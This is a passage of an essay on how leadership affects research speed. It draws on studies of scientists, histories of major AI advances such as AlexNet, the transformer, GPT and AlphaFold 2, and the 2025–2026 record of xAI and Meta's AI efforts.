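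HHMI may have spotted promise that the prizes did not reflect. Its scientists may also have gained from extra money, higher status and better students, which have little to do with patience. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite. The comparison is still one of the most useful for judging leaders, because HHMI made firm decisions about people but gave them freedom over their approach, much as Bell Labs did.

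### When a star scientist dies

Nobody can randomly assign famous leaders to research fields, but an early death comes close to removing one at random, because its cause usually has nothing to do with the state of the research.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The stars had evidently contributed something their colleagues could not easily replace.

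*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), covers the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. After the deaths, their collaborators published much less in those fields, while other scientists published 8.6 per cent more. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not worked in the field before. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

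Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. One approach seems to have crowded out others, even though the stars could not order outsiders to do anything. The effect could be worse in a company, where a director can forbid an approach altogether. But a director, unlike a university star, can also order people to try something different.

The newcomers came from other fields, which may have lost what the new one gained. Publishing more papers also doesn't necessarily bring a field closer to a discovery. In Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, Azoulay says, "The conclusion of this paper is not that stars are bad," only that they may "overstay their welcome" once they reach the top.

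### Leaders who know the work

Amanda Goodall's *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) provides better evidence in favour of leaders. She followed British universities over time and found that their research tended to improve after they appointed an accomplished scholar as head. University heads she interviewed suggested that such leaders have more credibility with researchers and a better sense of what good research looks like.

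A university that is already improving may find it easier to attract a distinguished scholar, so the appointment could be partly a result of the improvement. A university head also oversees too many departments to choose anyone's experiments. If the effect is real, it probably works through hiring, money and standards. It would support Kelly's opinion that research needs a leader who understands research, but it provides little evidence about leaders whose expertise is in engineering.

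### How much of this applies to AI

Very little of the evidence is about AI. Contribution statements come mostly from biology and medicine, and the studies of funding and star scientists cover only the life sciences. Engineering and computing were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern Wu and colleagues found in papers. Their data covered only journals, but computer scientists publish many of their most important results at conferences.

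In one test, Huang and Xie applied the old disruption index to 276 computer science papers that had won Test of Time awards, which conferences give to papers that have proved important years later. The index ranked a winner above an ordinary paper only 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Any conclusion about computer science that rests on that index is therefore weak.

Pei and colleagues studied 76,749 computer science papers. First authors contributed the most to the writing, and contributions fell steadily down the list of names, as one would expect where students work under an adviser. But the study did not test whether this arrangement produces better ideas. None of these researchers could study what AI companies keep secret, or count directors who change a laboratory's research direction without being named on its papers.

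### Which decisions the studies concern

The studies bear on the four leadership decisions unequally, and none tests whether a leader chose a good goal.

| Evidence | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Choice of approach, and how many people share in it |
| Wu and colleagues; Huang and Xie; Lin and colleagues | People and money, especially team size; indirectly, the number of approaches |
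| Kamal and Baten | People, especially how many newcomers to include |
| Azoulay and colleagues on HHMI | People and money, with the choice of approach left to the researcher |
| Azoulay and colleagues on star deaths | Number of approaches that survive in a field |
| Goodall | People, especially whom to put in charge |

None of these studies measures the time to a discovery. The HHMI study comes closest, because a higher rate of important papers means a shorter wait for the next one. If such papers appear at random but at a steady average rate, 96 per cent more of them would cut the average wait roughly in half. But HHMI lets its scientists change subjects, so the next important paper may be about a different question from the one they started with. For a company that needs a particular problem solved, the wait might be no shorter.

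## How the main advances in modern AI were made

The studies of research teams covered very little AI, but many of the people behind the field's main advances have described how they made them. Leaders played a different part in each of five advances that account for much of what AI can now do: the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012), the transformer (2017), OpenAI's GPT models, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020), and the reasoning models that companies have released since 2024.

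### AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network with several layers that recognises objects in photographs. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures far larger than any before it. After AlexNet, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none to almost all.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) traces AlexNet to Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, who believed that neural networks would keep improving as they got more data. In 2011 he persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written software for training networks on graphics chips. He spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer with two graphics cards, in his bedroom at his parents' house. Their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize,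 credited Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work.

No manager had asked for any of this. Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate Silicon Valley* adds that Krizhevsky had applied for a doctorate partly to put off getting a coding job.

But the students depended on two large projects that did have determined leaders. Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, began ImageNet in 2006 against conventional wisdom. She wanted pictures for every noun in English, and eventually paid online workers to label them. The chip company Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, released software in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Both leaders directed engineering, and neither had to know which method of image recognition would work best. Li left that question to an annual contest, which produced only marginal improvements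 in its first two years.

Without AlexNet, another network would probably have made a similar advance soon. DanNet, a 2011 network from a Swiss laboratory, had already won four image-recognition contests with smaller collections of pictures.

### The transformer

Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time and often lost information from the beginning before they reached the end. A transformer compares every word with every other and calculates how much each should affect the meaning of the rest. It can do these calculations simultaneously, which suits graphics chips.

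Jakob Uszkoreit began working on this method, self-attention, at Google around 2014. His team worked on answering questions typed into the search page, and managers had suddenly become interested in that work when Apple announced its voice assistant, Siri. They wanted better answers but did not ask him to replace the standard networks, known as LSTMs. In 2016 he and a few colleagues published promising results on very short pieces of text. The colleagues then moved on to using the method in Google's products, and he had to find new collaborators.

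Jakob Uszkoreit found his collaborators mostly by chance. Over lunch he suggested self-attention to Illia Polosukhin, who needed a faster way to answer search questions. Ashish Vaswani joined because he was looking for a big project, and two people working on a similar problem merged their project with this one. At first the group's translation program was only about as good as the best LSTM. Then, according to *Transformers*, a Financial Times account, a Google veteran named Noam Shazeer overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani talking in a hallway. Shazeer joined them and rewrote the program himself, and it improved sharply.

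The Google team that developed the transformer hurried to meet a conference deadline in May 2017, and their managers rarely asked about their progress. They removed parts of the model one at a time to see which ones it needed. The smaller version took 12 hours to train and the larger one three and a half days, so the team learned of a failure within a week. The larger version set a record for English-to-German translation.

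This is close to Polanyi's jigsaw, because people could see each other's work and joined wherever they had something to add. Such a project can also be fragile. Uszkoreit had already lost one set of collaborators, and a manager who gave him three good engineers in 2016 might have saved a year. But that manager would have had to believe in an idea that many specialists doubted, including Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist.

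### GPT and the decision to scale

A GPT model is a transformer that learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text before its makers adapt it to particular tasks. The first GPT had 117 million weights and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then made much larger versions, and GPT-3 (2020) could summarise, translate and write code.

When Alec Radford joined OpenAI in 2016, the company had a goal but "no idea how" to reach it, according to its co-founder Sam Altman. *What Does OpenAI Really Want?* (Levy, 2023) describes a small staff trying video games, robotics and anything else that might work. Radford wanted to find out whether language models were useful for anything. He trained one on 2 billion Reddit comments, but it failed. Greg Brockman, who ran the technical side, recalled that the attitude toward Radford was "let him do his thing".

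Radford's next model learned to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* explains that one unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by setting that unit by hand. In *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, Pearce dates the paper to April 2017 and thinks of it as "GPT-0".

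Radford needed computing power as well as freedom. He had co-founded a Boston start-up that sold software to insurers and other companies, and one of its investors told Pressman (2023, *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot revolution*) that Radford's research was going to need billions of dollars. OpenAI could offer him the freedom and some of the compute.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research chief, made the next decision. He saw the transformer paper, recognised at once what it could do and suggested that Radford try it. Radford told Levy that he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years. Sutskever understood the research well enough to know what his laboratory had been missing, though he had neither invented the method nor funded its invention.

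Adam D'Angelo, one of OpenAI's directors, said that the laboratory then had to run "more like an engineering organization" to exploit the transformer. Researchers could no longer each train their own model and publish an elegant paper about it.

Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, had seen an early version of the scaling results at the Chinese company Baidu. His team's speech recognition results improved smoothly as they added data and compute and enlarged the models. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when language models were one of several possibilities. Others were working on robotics, reasoning as a separate problem, and learning through games.

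OpenAI gave Dario Amodei between 50 and 60 per cent of its compute for GPT-3, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). The project was about 100 times the scale of GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Of the five cases, this is the best example of leaders choosing one approach and being right. They had some evidence for the choice, because they could see how smaller models improved with scale before paying for the large one. They knew less about what the large model would be able to do. Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, finds in Radford's papers a "gradual (and somewhat accidental)" realisation of how much these models could do.

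Amodei's group disagreed with OpenAI's other leaders about safety, releases and trust. Jack Clark, one of his allies, said the group spent half its time trying to convince other people and half working. Several members of the group left in December 2020 to found Anthropic.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Working out one shape by experiment can take years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a regular contest whose organisers withhold shapes that laboratories have only just measured. Predictions that score about 90 are roughly as accurate as experimental results.

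In protein folding, a manager asked for the result. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had been interested in the problem since he was a student. He started a team in 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The first version of the team's system, AlphaFold, won the 2018 CASP contest for predicting protein structures. It predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate step then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

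DeepMind decided that this design would never be accurate enough, even though it had just beaten every other group's. A team under John Jumper, whose background was in physics and chemistry, largely started again. In AlphaFold 2, a single network handles the entire prediction and outputs the positions of the atoms directly. The team also invented new forms of attention that account for geometry. For example, if one amino acid is 3 units from a second, which is 4 units from a third, then the first and third cannot be more than 7 units apart. The network passes information around triangles like this so that its predictions about different pairs agree.

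AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence that directed research can produce new methods. A director chose the problem and kept a team on it for four years, and the team produced both the result and the new methods. The team also dropped a winning design, a decision that researchers with careers invested in that design might have put off.

However, the problem was unusually well suited to this kind of leadership. Biologists had already published well over 100,000 measured protein shapes, so the team could train a network and score it the same week. Everyone agreed on what success meant, and the contest made it hard for anyone to fool themselves about their progress. Hassabis also left the new design to Jumper and his colleagues. His role was like Kelly's at Bell Labs, except that he specified the result he wanted much more exactly.

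### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train it by reinforcement learning on many problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method a few months later.

Reinforcement learning is decades old. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) suggests that it began to work on language models once ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of even one success in 1,000 attempts, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. A model that solves it once in 100 attempts will succeed about ten times in 1,000.

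If this is right, a forceful leader who ordered researchers to build reasoning models in 2017 would mostly have wasted the money. The quickest way to get them was to build better language models first, but few people knew that then.

The idea is harder to credit to one person because several people at OpenAI contributed. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, helped invent a method called Q*, which press reports in 2023 linked to reasoning. Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1, said in 2025 that research at OpenAI was bottom-up and that the company backed the project after the researchers showed it evidence.

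OpenAI then concentrated heavily on it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the improvements came from further training alone. This focus was not entirely a choice, because OpenAI had problems with its ordinary training.

### Comparing the five

| Advance | Who had the idea | Did a manager ask for it? | Rival approaches | Who concentrated effort on it | Time taken |
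|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sutskever, as a student | No | Older vision methods; DanNet | The students themselves | About a year |
| Transformer | Uszkoreit | No | Mainly LSTMs | Its eight authors, then OpenAI | Three years to the paper, three more to GPT-3 |
| GPT and scaling | Radford; Sutskever and Amodei for scaling | Not at first | Robotics, games, separate work on reasoning | OpenAI's leaders, with Amodei in charge of GPT-3 | About four years |
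| AlphaFold 2 | Hassabis chose the problem; Jumper's team devised the method | Yes | Dozens of outside groups; DeepMind's own first version | Hassabis | About four years |
| Reasoning models | Several OpenAI researchers, using older methods | Not at first, by Lightman's account | Training larger language models | OpenAI's leaders | About a year from the first reports to o1 |

In most of these cases, researchers found the idea with little direction, and leaders then concentrated people and compute on it. The students who made AlexNet didn't need leaders to do this, because two graphics cards were enough to train the model.

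Five successes can't show how often either half of the pattern fails. OpenAI also put serious effort into robotics and video games, and neither led directly to GPT. Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million to build a leading team, but the team broke up after fights over who controlled its work. Researchers describing their own famous discoveries may also exaggerate how free they were, because that makes a better story than following a manager's instructions.

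Google was slower than OpenAI to commit to very large transformers. Shazeer proposed to executives that the company replace its whole search index with a giant transformer, and even Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous. Google began using transformers for translation in 2018 and in search a year later, but OpenAI was the first to build a business on very large ones. Uszkoreit believes Google could have had GPT-3 or even GPT-3.5 in 2019 or 2020. OpenAI released those models in 2020 and 2022, so by his estimate, if Google had been bolder, it would have had GPT-3 at most a year earlier and GPT-3.5 about two or three years earlier.

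He is judging his own invention, and Google had reasons to hesitate. A search engine has to answer in milliseconds at very low cost, which large models could not do. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later argued that letting others go first had been an advantage. Still, all eight authors eventually left. Google had the idea, the chips and the money, but nobody with both the authority and the wish to put them together.

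Until April 2023, Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, trained large language models separately. Google then merged them and put Demis Hassabis in charge, and the combined laboratory announced its first Gemini models that December. The merger probably helped Google catch up, because a company can build only a few very large models at a time. But Google Brain did much of the work on the transformer, and DeepMind produced AlphaFold 2, while the two were separate. Nobody can yet tell whether the merged laboratory will produce as many new ideas.

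### A few large ideas or many small ones

The famous stories about AI are mostly about big ideas, so it would help to measure how much of the progress came from those ideas. Researchers usually measure a new method's contribution by how much compute it saves. If the old method needs 50 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10, the gain is fivefold.

An earlier study estimated that language-model methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without each of the well-known improvements and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together with the change from LSTMs to transformers, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would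 have predicted 21.7. The improvements evidently overlap, so a manager who adds up the gains claimed by different teams will overestimate the total gain.

The change to transformers behaved differently, because its gain grew with the size of the training run. It was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. By extending the curves to the levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at these figures:

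| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, to a total of roughly 3,400, the shares are calculated from logarithms. On these figures, two ideas account for 88 per cent of the progress.

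In 2020 OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, published a rule for dividing extra compute between larger models and more data. The rule put too much into larger models, and DeepMind published a better one in 2022. Researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments. If OpenAI had been the only laboratory working on scaling, the mistake might have lasted longer.

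The estimate for transformers rests on a very long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out how far the LSTM results had to be extrapolated to reach the scale of modern training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that LSTMs might have done better if people had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers.

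Better data may matter more than either large or small ideas about networks. In 2026 Patel and a colleague combined the standard network designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 12-fold gain from the data and a 3.7-fold gain from the designs. These were small models too, and the tests were fairly easy. According to the study, many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot measure. Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, but that neither fully explains the speed of progress.

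Slow, steady improvement can come from a single large idea as well as from many small ones, if the large idea's benefit grows with compute and companies buy more compute every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a survey of fields such as chess programs, in which progress tended to be incremental and fairly smooth, but that pattern alone does not show how many ideas were behind it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one type of modern transformer would appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A leader who saw only the first figure might think researchers were frequently producing new ideas.

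Strong direction should help if progress in AI comes from many small improvements or from cleaning data, because many people can work on different parts at once. If progress comes mostly from a few large ideas, the worst mistake a leader can make is to lose the person who has the next one.

Those ideas are also hard to recognise early. Suppose one method always halves the compute a model needs, while another makes no difference in a small test but reduces compute by a further factor of two with every tenfold increase in scale. In a training run a million times larger, the first method still reduces compute by a factor of 2, while the second reduces it by a factor of 64.

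*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale but suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If so, leaders who decided to scale also influenced which ideas researchers looked for, without having to think of any themselves. They may also have drawn attention away from methods that would have worked with less compute.

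### How the laboratories describe the balance

Leaders of AI laboratories now say their labs work on both scaling and innovation, but they give few details. Hassabis said in December 2025 that about half of Google DeepMind's effort went into each, and that he expected AGI to require both. He did not say whether he was measuring effort in people, money or compute.

Lightman, describing OpenAI, puts more weight on researchers' own initiative and says the company steps in once there is evidence. That matches what happened with Radford. But SemiAnalysis describes the leading laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning, so a researcher with a different idea may find it harder to get attention now than in 2016.

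Amodei puts the least weight on new ideas. He told Patel in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis from his 2017 memo, and Big Technology calls him perhaps the purest believer in scaling among the heads of AI laboratories. Even so, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay quoted by Willison, that the field is constantly coming up with ideas "large and small" that make models more efficient. A leader who believes the general direction is settled can therefore still need people to find better ways of following it.

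These statements also serve as advertising to researchers, many of whom want freedom, and to investors, who would rather hear about a plan. It would be more informative to know how many people at each laboratory can start a project without permission, and what happens to them when it fails.

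## What the AI companies of Musk and Zuckerberg show

If strong leadership speeds up engineering but not basic research, a leader who is good at building things should catch up quickly in AI but find new methods no faster than anyone else. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs its parent company Meta, have come closer than anyone to testing that prediction. Both were trying to overtake other laboratories, and both could spend billions of dollars without persuading many people first. This is only a rough test, because each man changed his staff, chips and data at about the same time.

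### Tesla's self-driving forecasts

Musk was directing AI work at Tesla long before he founded xAI. Tesla has spent years trying to make its cars drive themselves, and Musk publicly announced dates for reaching that goal, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No Tesla made the trip that year |
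| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla was selling rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car |

Tesla sold its first robotaxi rides in June 2025, and Musk announced the first ones without an employee on board in January 2026.

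Musk's rockets are often late too, so missed dates alone don't show that research differs from engineering. His 2021 explanation is more useful. He wrote that he had not expected self-driving to be so hard, and that it required solving a large part of AI. Nobody could list all the odd situations a car might meet, the way engineers can list the parts of a booster, or say how many were left. More than seven years after the first forecast, Tesla was still changing its basic method. Early in 2024 it gave customers a version in which a neural network, trained on recordings of human drivers, had replaced most of the driving rules its programmers had written.

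Musk also decided himself that cameras were enough, and rejected lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, used both and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because Waymo's project began in 2009 and its cars work only in areas it has mapped, while Musk wanted a cheap car that could drive anywhere. He may still be right about cameras. But Tesla began offering driverless rides more than five years after Waymo, even though it had a leader with nearly complete authority, plenty of money and recordings from millions of cars.

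### The rise, fall and rebuilding of xAI

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, several of them from DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. Its first big achievement was a construction project. In 2024 the company turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days by its own account, and then doubled the number of chips in about three months. Musk's methods should help most with this kind of work, and they seem to have helped here. xAI's Grok 4 briefly led a widely used ranking of AI models when it came out in July 2025.

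Other laboratories soon passed Grok 4. On 7 August 2025 Musk promised that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year and would be "crushingly good". In November he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI* reports, and missed that date too. By the time SpaceX went public in June, more than ten competitors had better models than Grok 4, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*.

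Musk was closely involved in xAI while it fell behind. The Information describes him as an extremely demanding boss who, once he focuses on a problem, tends to fire people or make them miserable enough to quit. It had reported his dissatisfaction with Grok's progress a week before two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026. Wu had led the teams working on reasoning.

By mid-March, nine of xAI's eleven co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, adds that the company had reportedly paused its most ambitious project, an agent meant to do any office worker's job. The project's leader had left a few weeks after taking over.

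Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He attributed the departures to reorganisation and said that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones. He also apologised to the talented applicants xAI had turned away, and went back through the rejected applications. His statement was an unusually frank admission that nearly three years under his control had not produced a well-organised laboratory, though he also conveniently put much of the blame on people who had left.

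The last co-founder, Ross Nordeen, was gone by June. Gizmodo says Musk reportedly forced him out, and that Nordeen abruptly lost access to the company's systems. LeCun then called xAI "kind of a failure, frankly". He thought that it could not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, and that it rented out its huge data centre because it had no other way to recover the cost.

His verdict soon looked premature. The company, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the model 61 points on an index that combines the results of many tests. That was 23 points more than Grok 4.3, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's best models.

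### Meta starts again

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Zuckerberg already had a famous research laboratory and one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, but the model was a disappointment. He then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes both men as answering their rivals with "the full force of their empires".

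LeCun, who founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. Meta was putting most of its effort into large language models, which he doubted could reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, Meta has lost one of the employees best placed to find an alternative, though the loss would not appear in the scores of its next few language models.

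The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as a first step in scaling. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories. Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October, fourteen months after the overhaul began. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026). Griffin warned in the same article that companies can game the usual tests.

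### How close they came

Artificial Analysis changes its tests every few months as models master the old ones, so scores from different dates are not comparable. In September 2026, it dropped a science test that models had mastered and added more private tests, which companies cannot train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each row of the table shows how far each company was from the leader on one date.

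| Date in 2026 | Best model listed | SpaceXAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 |
| 12 August | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Grok 4.6: 61 | – |
| Mid-October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | – | Muse Wonder Full: 56 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Not in the top five | Muse Wonder Full: 50 at most |

Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reports the mid-October scores, in which Muse Wonder Full beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both on 53. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis launched a harder version of the index, in which private tests or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of the score. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less. It still came first in one of the nine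 tests, which requires models to reason about long documents.

Grok seems to have lost even more ground. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives the model 31 points on the index, against a median of 41 for comparable models. The page does not list the index version, but it is probably the new one.

One explanation is that the old tests overstated the abilities of models that companies had trained for similar tasks. Another is that the new version gives more weight to science and difficult coding, where Anthropic and OpenAI are strong. The change also widened the gap between the leader and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open model had been 3 points behind on the previous version. On the new one, the best model already available to download was 26 points behind, and a stronger model whose maker had not yet released the weights was 12 points behind. Under either explanation,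 SpaceXAI and Meta had come close to the leaders on one set of tasks but had not matched them overall.

The leading AI companies also kept improving their models. In August, Musk said that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, still in training, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 should pass it in "2 or 3 months". Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before he spoke, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Fable 5.2 soon topped the index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It still led at its highest setting on 27 November, when thezvi reviewed OpenAI's latest models in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

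### Catching up and discovering

One reading of this record is that a forceful leader with a lot of money can close a large gap in AI within about a year, so research must respond to direction much as rocketry does. Another is that Musk and Zuckerberg were doing mostly engineering, because they were repeating what other laboratories had already shown to work.

The difference matters because a follower has far less to search. In the earlier example with ten approaches, a single team needs 5.5 years on average to find the right one. A team that hears which approach worked needs one year, so it appears more than five times as fast even if its leader is no better.

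AI companies that start late can learn a great deal from their rivals. Google published the transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind published scaling laws, and DeepSeek published a way to train reasoning models. People who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, as Musk told Patel. Even a company that learns no details can see from a rival's product that a result is possible, which removes much of the uncertainty that slows research.

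But catching up is difficult. Meta had money, chips and the same papers as everyone else, and Llama 4 was still disappointing. Published methods leave out much of the practical work, such as how to clean the data or keep a very large training run stable. A leader who can tell that an organisation is doing this work badly, and replaces it, may save years. The first reading is therefore right that direction speeds up difficult work, but here that work was catching up rather than discovering a new method.

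The timing also weakens the first reading. Only two laboratories had a model above 50 on the index in early June 2026, but by 17 July six did, as Artificial Analysis reported. One was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, ahead of Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. With so many companies catching up that summer, neither Musk's leadership nor Zuckerberg's can be the main reason a laboratory could catch up.

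### What the two companies have added

Neither company's account of its recent models describes a new way for a model to learn. SpaceXAI said it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of new Nvidia chips, using data it had filtered to remove duplicates and poor material. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* adds that Cursor, which makes coding tools, helped with the training. Patel's experiments suggested that cleaner data can improve a model more than a new network design can.

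For Grok 4.8, Musk's engineers replaced two widely used software packages, JAX and SGLang, with their own code in C and C++, languages that give programmers closer control of the chips. In a post quoted by The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, Musk said they had rewritten all the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, and he credited Starlink engineers with some of the work. Few other AI companies could borrow satellite engineers, so having one person in charge of several companies was an advantage here. But new software can make training faster without changing what the model learns from each example.

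Musk would probably not accept the distinction. In 2025 he referred to AI engineering as something "called 'research' by the pompous".

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes its progress to scaling in both stages of training. Meta also compared its models' scores on the kinds of task it had trained them for with their scores on unfamiliar tasks. Given its score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than an earlier Muse model's results would have predicted. Meta says this is because the new model started from a larger and stronger base.

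If that is right, scaling helps models to generalise, which is the ability Sutskever thinks they lack. But Meta did not test how many examples the model needs to learn a new skill, so the result does not refute him. Meta also advertises "Active Memory" and "Active Focus", its names for abilities such as remembering a user's circumstances or trying another approach when stuck, but the announcement does not explain how Meta achieved them.

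Companies keep their methods secret, so either one may have made an important discovery that outsiders don't know about. If rivals began copying their methods, that would be stronger evidence of a discovery. Meta's older laboratory met that standard under LeCun's much looser direction. Its researchers created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers now use to build neural networks, and the first Llama model, which many outside groups adapted. A separate product group built Llama 4, so that model's failure is only weak evidence against giving researchers freedom.

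### The leader, the chips and the people

Musk was in charge of xAI both when Grok fell behind more than ten competitors and when it later gained 23 points, so his presence alone cannot explain the gain. In between, the company got newer chips, lost most of its founders, cleaned its data and started working with Cursor. SpaceX then agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A leader who has trouble hiring top researchers, the problem LeCun had pointed to, can still buy a company that already employs good people.

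Musk's decisions caused several of those changes, and he deserves credit for them. He scrapped an organisation within weeks of deciding that it was wrong, when a more cautious owner might have spent another year defending it. But he had also built that organisation himself. A fair estimate of his effect on speed would have to subtract the time xAI lost when the people leading its reasoning work and its main agent project left, which nobody outside the company can measure.

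Compute is easier to rule out as the whole explanation for Meta's improvement, because the company already had an enormous supply of chips when Llama 4 failed. New people and management probably helped a lot, although Muse Wonder also benefited from a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Zuckerberg's contribution was decisions about people and money. He decided that the old organisation had failed, chose Wang and paid for the replacement.

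## How scarce computing power changes the case

Musk and Zuckerberg could buy chips faster than almost anyone, but their researchers still had to share them. In Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, one helper can try a piece without interrupting the others, whereas an AI researcher who uses a thousand chips for a week keeps colleagues from using them. Even a leader who wants researchers to choose their own approaches has to decide which experiments get compute, or delegate that decision.

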